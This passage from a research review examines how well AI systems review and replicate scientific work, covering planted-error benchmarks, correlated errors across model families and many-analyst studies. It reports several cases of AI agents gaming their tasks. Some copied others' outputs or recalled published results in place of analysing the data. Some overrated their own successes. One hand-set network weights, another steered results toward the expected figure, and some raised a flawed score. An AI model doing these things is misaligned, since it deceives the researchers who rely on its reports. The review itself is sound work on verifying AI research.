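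No one counted false alarms either, so a system that objected to every sentence would have done very well on the planted errors that weren't omissions. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, while looking for roughly nine planted errors in each. Many of these comments must be duplicates, and some probably point to real faults that the papers already had. But an editor who pools every system's output has to read them all. The systems that found the most errors also generally made the most comments.

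### Kinds of error, and false alarms

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, of four types and three levels of severity, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. They gave twelve reviewing systems both the altered and unaltered papers, so they could also measure false alarms. The table shows the average share of planted errors caught, excluding systems that caught almost none.

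| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle / clear / blatant | Machine learning: subtle / clear / blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 13% / 24% | 22% / 31% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 59% / 72% | 57% / 70% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 40% / 59% | 55% / 59% / 64% |
| General | 54% / 41% / 69% | 71% / 45% / 81% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to catch in every row, but among general errors, the middle level ("clear") was the hardest. A subtle general error might be a typo, while a clear one might be a result that doesn't fit the described method or a reference to evidence that the paper doesn't contain. The systems were therefore better at proofreading than at noticing mismatches between methods and results, though noticing mismatches matters far more when checking an experiment. This difference appears in both fields, but Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test it for significance.

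Most systems missed most citation errors in astrophysics papers, because catching them often requires reading the cited paper. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewing system, always retrieves cited papers and caught 47% of the errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have retrieved cited papers but never did, and caught 27% even with its most detailed instructions.

This pair also shows that two reviewers can both miss many errors even when their misses are nearly independent. Both used Claude Opus 4.7, though Skepthical combined it with models from Google and OpenAI. The correlation between their catches (φ) was 0.27 across all the astrophysics errors, but about 0.04, close to independent, on citations and numbers, where each used different evidence or ran its own checks. Given their miss rates, this implies that both systems would miss about 2% of numerical errors but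 about 40% of citation errors, because each is weak at reviewing citations.

The correlations between other pairs were at most 0.54. They don't show whether models from one family miss the same errors, because Zubeldia and colleagues pooled the single models from all three companies for this comparison.

False alarms turned out to be fairly rare. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable, and the judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Measuring both kinds of mistake can change which reviewer looks best. When GPT-5.5 received a short list of things to check in place of the full instructions, it caught 69% of the astrophysics errors, up from 61%, but its share of false objections rose from 3% to 17%. Litvak's test would have recorded only the improvement. (Language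 models and automatic checks decided which objections were false, so an objection that misled the reviewer could have misled the judges too.)

Neither benchmark shows how well AI reviewers find real errors, because nobody knows how common each type is. Litvak spread the errors evenly over categories, and Zubeldia and colleagues weighted four types equally. If a third of the serious faults in real papers are omissions, a reviewer that catches 71 of these 100 errors could do much worse in practice. It also matters who writes the errors. *FLAWS*, a benchmark by Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), generates its errors automatically, while *SciReview* has specialists insert conceptual errors and explain why each is wrong. Specialists can probably write more realistic errors, but they too can only plant mistakes they think of.

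### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture could in principle estimate the number of errors in a real paper without anyone planting errors in it. Ecologists can use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12 errors, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the errors in the paper, and that came to 10, there must be 15 altogether. In general:

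estimated total = n₁·n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so one error is estimated to remain.

But if the paper also has ten omissions that neither reviewer would notice, the true total is 25, and 11 errors remain. The two lists and their overlap are the same as before, so the estimate is still 15. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not reveal the ten omissions.

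The estimate can also be badly wrong when the blind spot is only partial. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, two checkers would each find about 80 of the 100 errors, with 73 in common. Their lists together would contain 87 errors, and the formula gives a total of 87.7, so a laboratory would conclude that less than one error was left. In fact 13 would remain, almost all of them hard.

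The reason is that the formula assumes independence. If the reviewers catch a share c₁ and c₂ of all N errors, and their catches have covariance C, the expected overlap is N(c₁c₂ + C). The estimate therefore comes out at about:

N × c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + C)

This estimate is too low when C is positive and too high when C is negative. C might be negative if one reviewer reads only the statistics and the other only the code. If they found 12 and 10 errors with just 2 in common, the formula would give 60, but the overlap may be small only because they were looking in different places.

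Litvak suggests a related way to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If AI reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, one could multiply the number they find in real papers by ten. Litvak points out that this fails for a type that no system catches, because multiplying zero still gives zero. Planted errors are still useful as a warning. If two reviewers both miss every planted omission, nobody should believe an estimate from the same two reviewers that only one error remains.

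### Two runs of the same model

Measuring the effect of adding a reviewer from a different model family requires a baseline in which the same model reviews the paper twice, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose one model finds 60 of 100 errors, and adding a model from another family brings the total to 75. If a second run of the first model would have brought the total to 70, the different family accounts for only five of the 15 additional errors.

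In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a study of AI code review, Kwon (2026) planted defects in eight programs and had each program reviewed three times, for 24 attempts in all. Reviewers from two model families, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, found the defect in 14 attempts. In another version, each reviewer then saw the other family's list of findings and revised its own, and they found the defect in 18 attempts. Kwon at first attributed the improvement to seeing the other family's list.

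Kwon then ran a control in which the reviewers took a second look without seeing that list. They found the defect in 22 attempts, so Kwon withdrew the explanation. Even the benefit of a second look is doubtful. The two versions with a second look began with the same prompts, yet found 15 and 20 defects before the second look started. That difference of five is larger than the three and two defects the second look added, all in a single program.

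Kwon didn't verify that the model versions and settings were the same in both runs, so some of the difference may not be due to chance. Three attempts at one program are also much less informative than attempts at three different programs. When Kwon allowed for this, the p-value for the strongest result, 22 against 14, rose from 0.017 to 0.0625, which isn't significant by the usual standard. The claim Kwon withdrew was about sharing lists, and the experiment doesn't show that model families make no difference. But anyone comparing two families on a couple of dozen attempts could easily mistake this much variation between runs for a family effect.

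Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. This makes it more likely that the rise from 71 to 93 came from real differences between systems. However, Litvak gives no figures for the repeats and didn't vary the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Repeated reviews may therefore add almost nothing on psychology papers and quite a lot on code, so each task needs its own baseline. The Nature-family study has no such baseline, because each model reviewed each paper only once. If two runs of GPT-5.2 also matched on 21% of their criticisms, a model from another company would be no more independent than a rerun. If the runs matched on far more, using models from three companies would have added some diversity. (Two runs can exceed 25% if one criticism matches several.) Comparisons also need to control for the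 length of the list. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, the share of good human criticisms that it also raised went from 27% to 42%, without any second reviewer.

### When an AI system wrote the paper

Humans wrote most of the papers in these studies. When an AI writes the paper, an AI reviewer may share tendencies with the writer as well as with the other reviewers.

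Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source file of each paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher, though Baumann and colleagues regard the edits as cosmetic. The rewritten papers also resembled each other more than the originals did. Reviewers may prefer the model's style, as in the experiments on self-preference, but the model had also read an AI reviewer's criticisms and could tailor the rewrite to them. An AI experimenter that revises its report after an AI review could do the same.

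Baumann and colleagues want AI reviewers to be resistant to this before anyone relies on them. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, replies that no reviewer can be, because authors will aim at whatever signs of quality a machine can detect. One such sign is that a result holds on several datasets, which Hullman notes may reflect a real capability or a leak that the datasets share. An AI author could learn to add more datasets, and a panel of AI reviewers that all look for this sign would trust the result more even though the leak remained.

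Neither argument settles whether AI reviewers miss more errors in papers by their own model family, and planted errors are a poor test of this. The errors left in an experimenter's report are ones it failed to notice, whereas someone who plants an error chooses it for other reasons. A reviewer from the same model family might therefore catch most planted errors but very few of the experimenter's own.

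The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues contains a rough comparison of this kind, because a Claude model planted the errors in the astrophysics papers and a Gemini model planted those in the machine learning papers. If models are worse at spotting errors from their own family, Claude's lead over Gemini as a reviewer should be bigger on the errors Gemini planted than on those Claude planted.

| Instructions to the reviewer | Claude's lead on errors planted by Claude | Claude's lead on errors planted by Gemini |
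|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 25 points | 33 points |
| Short list of things to check | 32 points | 17 points |
| Full instructions | 16 points | 21 points |

The prediction holds for two sets of instructions and clearly fails for the third. The field varies with the model that planted the errors, so it could explain differences in either direction. The errors were also inserted on instruction, so they aren't mistakes that the model was unable to detect. A proper test would collect real mistakes in reports by several AI experimenters, have a reviewer from each model family read every report, and run each review at least twice.

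## Studies of AI systems that replicate or reanalyse research

An AI replicator produces its own result, so it can contradict an experimenter even when no reviewer has spotted a mistake. If the two results match, both may be right, or both systems may have made the same wrong choice. Scientists faced this problem with human replicators long before AI systems could run experiments.

### When people repeat the work

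In a many-analyst study, several teams test the same hypothesis on the same data without seeing one another's work. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds) (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*). In a study of immigration policy by Breznau and colleagues (2022), 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect, and the factors the researchers identified left 95.2% of the variation in their results unexplained.

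Many-analyst studies deliberately recruit separate teams, but researchers can also replicate their own studies. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, found that published psychology replications succeeded more often when they shared an author with the original study.

Researchers may succeed more often at replicating their own findings because they repeat their own mistakes, but the higher success rate doesn't prove that shared authorship leads to false confirmations. The original team knows details that the article leaves out, so it may run the experiment better than outsiders do. It may also decide not to publish a failed replication of its own finding, and outsiders may choose findings they already doubt.

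An AI replicator from the same model family as the experimenter may fill gaps in a report with the same guesses, which helps if the guesses are right but misleads if they are wrong. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* had agents redo the analyses of 48 social science papers without the original code. One of the papers didn't explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Opus 4.6 took 100 to mean Democrats, while GPT-5.4 correctly chose 200. If a second agent had also guessed 100, its result would have seemed to confirm the mistake.

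### Five thousand analyses of three questions

Many-analyst studies are cheap to run with AI agents. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu generated 4,946 analyses with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The data came from the referee study, METR's randomised trial of AI-assisted programming, and surveys of American voters. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to use.

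The agents often reached opposite conclusions. On the voter surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that had passed an AI audit. Their conclusions also depended heavily on their instructions. Some agents read that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were explicitly encouraged to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible made little difference.

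Different models given the same instructions also diverged substantially on the referee data and the programming trial, but much less on the voter surveys.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also audited the analyses, reading the full record of each. It passed 3,303, or 67%. (Balaji and colleagues cite a pass rate of 86%, probably from another version of the study.) The audit removed many of the analyses in which the AI analyst had searched for supporting results, but the results of the remaining analyses still tended toward the conclusion their instructions favoured.

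Sonnet was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, so it judged some of its own work. When the analysts had neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of its own analyses and 19% to 29% of each other model's. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or it may have missed the same errors as an auditor that it made as an analyst. It was not always lenient with itself, since it rejected 48% of its own analyses when the instructions pushed hardest for confirmation. An auditor from another developer would have helped to separate the two explanations.

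In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings of the referee study from their training data and never analysed the dataset. Anyone who read only their final reports could have mistaken this for a successful replication. Using a different model family offers little protection, because both families may have learned the same published result, even if that result is wrong.

Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and allowed them to depart from it. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate. This suggests that the team described its method clearly, but the agents would probably have clustered just as closely around the result of a bad method if it had been described clearly.

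### A wide spread around a shared choice

When replicators disagree a lot, it is tempting to conclude that they work independently, and that the truth probably lies near the middle. Neither follows. Suppose that replicator *i* gets this result:

result = truth + b + eᵢ

Here b is an error that all the replicators share, and eᵢ is an error specific to replicator i. The spread of results depends only on the eᵢ, and adding more replicators doesn't remove b.

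If b has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across many experiments and eᵢ has one of 5, two replicators' errors correlate at 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8, even though their results typically differ by five or six points, which may look like healthy disagreement. In the leaky fine-tuning experiment, a hundred replicators with different training settings might get rates anywhere between 6% and 18%, all far below the true 27%.

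*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a possible real case of correlated errors. In a design modelled on a study of 164 human teams, 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American exchange-traded fund between 2015 and 2024. On one hypothesis, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. These findings can both be true if the price per share rose. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents.

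Despite this spread, all 150 agents estimated change by fitting a straight trend line. In the human study, 58% of teams had worked with relative changes, an approach no agent tried. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have favoured a trend line, and using one isn't necessarily a mistake. But if it were, the disagreement about volume would not have revealed it.

Gao and Xiao then gave the same task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents. The Codex and Claude agents agreed closely on the two questions that left little room for interpretation. Both groups found a median fall of 6.2% a year in the quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices), and the median rise in volatility was 2.9% for Codex and 3.1% for Claude. To measure volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who asked only Codex agents would therefore see almost complete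 agreement on a measure that most Claude agents did not use.

Different models from the same developer can also choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used variance ratios. Both are accepted methods. This difference is a reason to mix models, but the agents could still share an error that these choices don't affect.

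### Copying the best-rated papers

After the Claude agents finished their papers, Gao and Xiao gave them written AI reviews and let them revise. About 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of results hardly changed. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away.

The agents then saw the five highest-rated papers and revised again. The spread fell by 80–99% among agents whose measures converged. Of the agents that had measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, 71% switched to the variance ratios in the top papers.

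Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mainly imitating. Good arguments in the top papers could also have led the agents to switch to variance ratios, but the results on the volume question make this less likely to be the full explanation. On that question, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. A good argument for either measure should have moved most agents in one direction.

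Agents may also copy results without being asked to. In trial runs where the agents' workspaces were not isolated from one another, some agents found and copied others' outputs. In early versions of *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, agents with access to the published results often copied them. A laboratory that wants a replication to count as separate evidence therefore has to record the replicator's first result before showing it anyone else's, and prevent it from opening files containing other results.

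### A second vendor reanalyses ten papers

Gao and Xiao next built a system to test how much a published conclusion depends on its authors' choices. One agent lists alternative ways to do the analysis, a second rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the code. They applied the system to ten papers from a management journal and counted how many of the valid analyses gave a statistically significant effect in the published direction.

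GPT-5.6 Sol then repeated the whole process without seeing the first set of assessments. The overall verdicts matched for six of the ten papers. The two sets of assessments agreed on about 66% of the 334 options that both had considered.

For one paper, the first assessment found no significant results among 180 analyses, while the second found that 38% supported the paper. The assessments differed mainly in which significance test they treated as appropriate. A third model agreed with the second, but a majority doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the two tests answer different questions.

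The systems also disagreed about a study whose groups were already on different trends before the event under study. The difference in trends was almost as large as the published effect, so the first system adjusted every analysis for it, and only 10% supported the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed that adjustment, and 46% of its analyses supported the paper. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling several models' proposals. Pooling is safer than voting on them, because a majority could reject an objection that only one model raised.

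The code-checking agents also caught some serious mistakes by other agents. One agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and another had let the real effect contaminate its placebo test, which should find no effect. Both mistakes would have produced plausible numbers, and the checking agents found them before any human did. However, nobody planted errors in the code, so the share of errors that the checkers missed cannot be determined.

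### How replicators of machine learning papers fail

The benchmark RECLAIM, which tests whether agents can reproduce 100 machine learning papers, shows in more detail how agents fail. Salunkhe and colleagues had four agents from four developers attempt each paper once. A language model then assigned a main outcome to each of the 400 attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment but missed the published result | 76 |
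| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the released files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

Qwen3.6-27B accounted for 19 of the 31 attempts that ended before producing a number, but other failures were common to all four models. On papers without released code, each agent ran the wrong experiment or failed to check a rewritten method in 12 to 18 of its 33 attempts. Stronger agents were no less likely to measure the wrong file. On seven papers, the released configuration or model description contradicted the paper, which could mislead agents of any model family if they relied on it.

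Agents can fail in the same ways but on different papers. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions across the four agents, so all four must have failed on at least 27 of the 100 papers. If the failures had been independent and every paper equally hard, all four would have failed on about 44. The totals alone are compatible with failures that overlap more or less than chance, but someone could count the actual number from the attempts, which are public.

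Until replicators get better, a failed replication is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 90% of published results are sound, and a replicator reproduces 40% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. One failure lowers the probability that a result is sound from 90% to only 85%. A second failure lowers it to 78% if the two replicators fail independently, but doesn't change it if the second replicator always fails where the first does.

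The replicators' own verdicts were unreliable, with some overcounting successes and others undercounting them. MiniMax-M2.7 rated 43 of its attempts successful, while the auditor approved 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 19 successful, while the auditor approved 27. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5, which has a different developer from all four agents. Salunkhe and colleagues checked it against human graders who didn't see its scores, and they report an F1 score of 0.82 for the verdict "reproduced". If the graders and the auditor each approved 73 attempts, about 60 attempts were approved by both.

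RECLAIM also fixes in advance what counts as success, whereas Hans and Bilionis let the replicating agent choose which of a paper's claims to test and how closely each result must match. In 12 runs on four papers, the agents met all 158 of the targets they had set. When runs were repeated on the same paper, the agents chose different targets and acceptance rules. A perfect score is some evidence that the replication was complete, but a second agent that sets its own standard may confirm an easier version of the claim.

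### One model as tool, rival and judge

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Faraday to reproduce figures from scientific papers within an hour. Faraday plans the work and can delegate the programming to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also attempts the same tasks alone, as one of the systems compared with Faraday, and then judges all the attempts. Its scores as judge were also the reward in Faraday's training.

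According to this judge, Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the tasks Faraday had trained on and 60% of new ones. The judge had the original figure and could run the replicator's code, so it had much more evidence than a written report would provide. But if GPT-5.5 made a mistake as the programmer and missed the same mistake as the judge, Faraday would lose no points and so would not be trained to prevent it.

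The judge rated Claude above GPT-5.5 on average, so there is no sign of strong self-preference. A milder bias could still have reduced Claude's lead. A bias toward GPT-5.5's code could help both sides when the judge compares Faraday with GPT-5.5 alone, but only Faraday when the judge compares it with Claude.

Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a PhD or were working towards one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

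| Who is compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The judge with itself, in two separate runs | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge with people | 0.19 | 60% |

The judge's rankings matched each other across runs far more closely than they matched people's rankings. Getting the same ranking from a second run was therefore poor evidence that the ranking was right. People also didn't agree with one another very well, so their rankings are a noisy standard. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks could well be higher.

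In a second study, people compared attempts in which the judge had given Faraday a large lead, and they preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. This supports the judge's clearest verdicts, but Falck and colleagues point out that it can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

One example from Falck and colleagues is encouraging for mixed teams. The task was to train a network to produce a precisely timed signal, and the first attempts failed. Faraday's coding tool then began to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing the paper's claim. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5 working alone took a similar shortcut, steering the network towards the expected behaviour and choosing a favourable version. Faraday, a much smaller model with different training, therefore caught a shortcut that the larger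 model behind its coding tool had started to take, although Falck and colleagues picked this example from the tasks where Faraday's lead was greatest.

### Two projects judged by the original researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

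The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the faults they described were serious. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented the lack of an effect as a substantive finding.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding system and saw nearly all the same failures. This is a reason not to assume that another developer's model will have different weaknesses, but the result comes from only one run on one question, and both the model and the software around it changed.

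It would be particularly bad for replication if AI agents shared a habit of running experiments that are too small. Suppose an effect is real, but each agent's experiment has only a 20% chance of detecting it. Two agents will both find nothing 64% of the time, even if their results are otherwise independent. The second null result would look like confirmation of the first.

AI review identified many of the failures but didn't prevent them. The agents submitted their papers to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued with the same approach. The AI reviewers deserve some credit, although a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have rejected these two. Elsewhere, automated review has been too lenient. Salunkhe and colleagues cite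 a benchmark in which it accepted 10 of 45 AI-generated manuscripts, and 59% of the human reviews of those ten reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

### Experiments scored by a fixed benchmark

Many AI-run research projects score each idea automatically instead of using judges. Kirgis and colleagues describe an example from alignment research, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, which Wen and colleagues built in 2026. Several agents work in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The trained model's performance determines the score, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents improved on a limited human baseline.

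Neither a familiar writing style nor a reviewer's own reasoning can raise an automatic score. But agents that try many ideas and keep the highest-scoring one will partly select for luck. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless ideas, each of which leaves the model's true accuracy at 70%, and their scores on a 1,000-question test vary independently. The highest score will average about 73.6%. A replicator that only recalculated that score from the same answers would confirm the apparent improvement. On held-out questions, which played no part in the choice, the chosen idea would average 70%.

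As in the leaky fine-tuning experiment, new questions don't help if the same faulty grader marks the answers. If the grader scores confident answers as honest, agents can raise the score by making the model more confident. Replicators from every model family would confirm the gain, because the score does rise and the error is in interpreting it as a gain in honesty.

Comparing the agents with people who had the same time and benchmark shows whether the task was easy and whether the agents are better at raising the score. But the people may have exploited the same flaw. To find it, somebody has to read a sample of the model's answers or measure honesty another way, preferably without knowing which answers came from the winning method.

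### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given the same false experimental result to replicators from the experimenter's model family and to replicators from other families. Such a study would be the most direct way to learn whether replication is more trustworthy when the replicator comes from a different family.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* comes fairly close to measuring correlated errors. It gave several agents the same papers and graded how closely each agent's results matched the published numbers. Pairs of agents received exactly the same grade on 33% to 55% of papers, but two agents with the same grade may have made errors in opposite directions. The selected papers had also all passed a human check of reproducibility, so the study does not test whether agents falsely confirm results that cannot be reproduced.

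This result and Gao and Xiao's suggest that agents from different families often make different choices when a paper leaves room for them, which gives a mixed pair more chances to disagree. But Kirgis and colleagues and Salunkhe and colleagues found failures common to several developers' models, so agents from different families can still fail in the same way. None of these studies shows how often a false result would survive replication by an agent from the same family as the original or from a different one.

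A direct test would start with false results that experimenters from two families, A and B, had mistakenly produced and believed. Replicators from both families would then try to reproduce every result. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Confirmed by replicator A | Confirmed by replicator B |
|---|---|---|
| False results from experimenter A | 50% | 30% |
| False results from experimenter B | 25% | 35% |

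A shared family appears to add 20 percentage points to the rate of false confirmation when only A's results are considered, and 10 points when only B's are. The average of 15 points allows for the possibility that one replicator confirms more results overall and that one experimenter's mistakes are easier to repeat.

The replicators would also need to attempt true results, because a replicator that rarely gets any experiment to work will confirm few false results without being a good checker. Each replicator would have to attempt each result several times, because outcomes can vary between runs. When *Read the Paper, Write the Code* ran the same agent on the same papers again, between 25% and 32% of the paired estimates differed by more than 1.96 times the original paper's standard error.

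The test should include one version in which the replicators receive the experimenter's files and another in which they collect their own data, because a flaw in the files could mislead both families equally.
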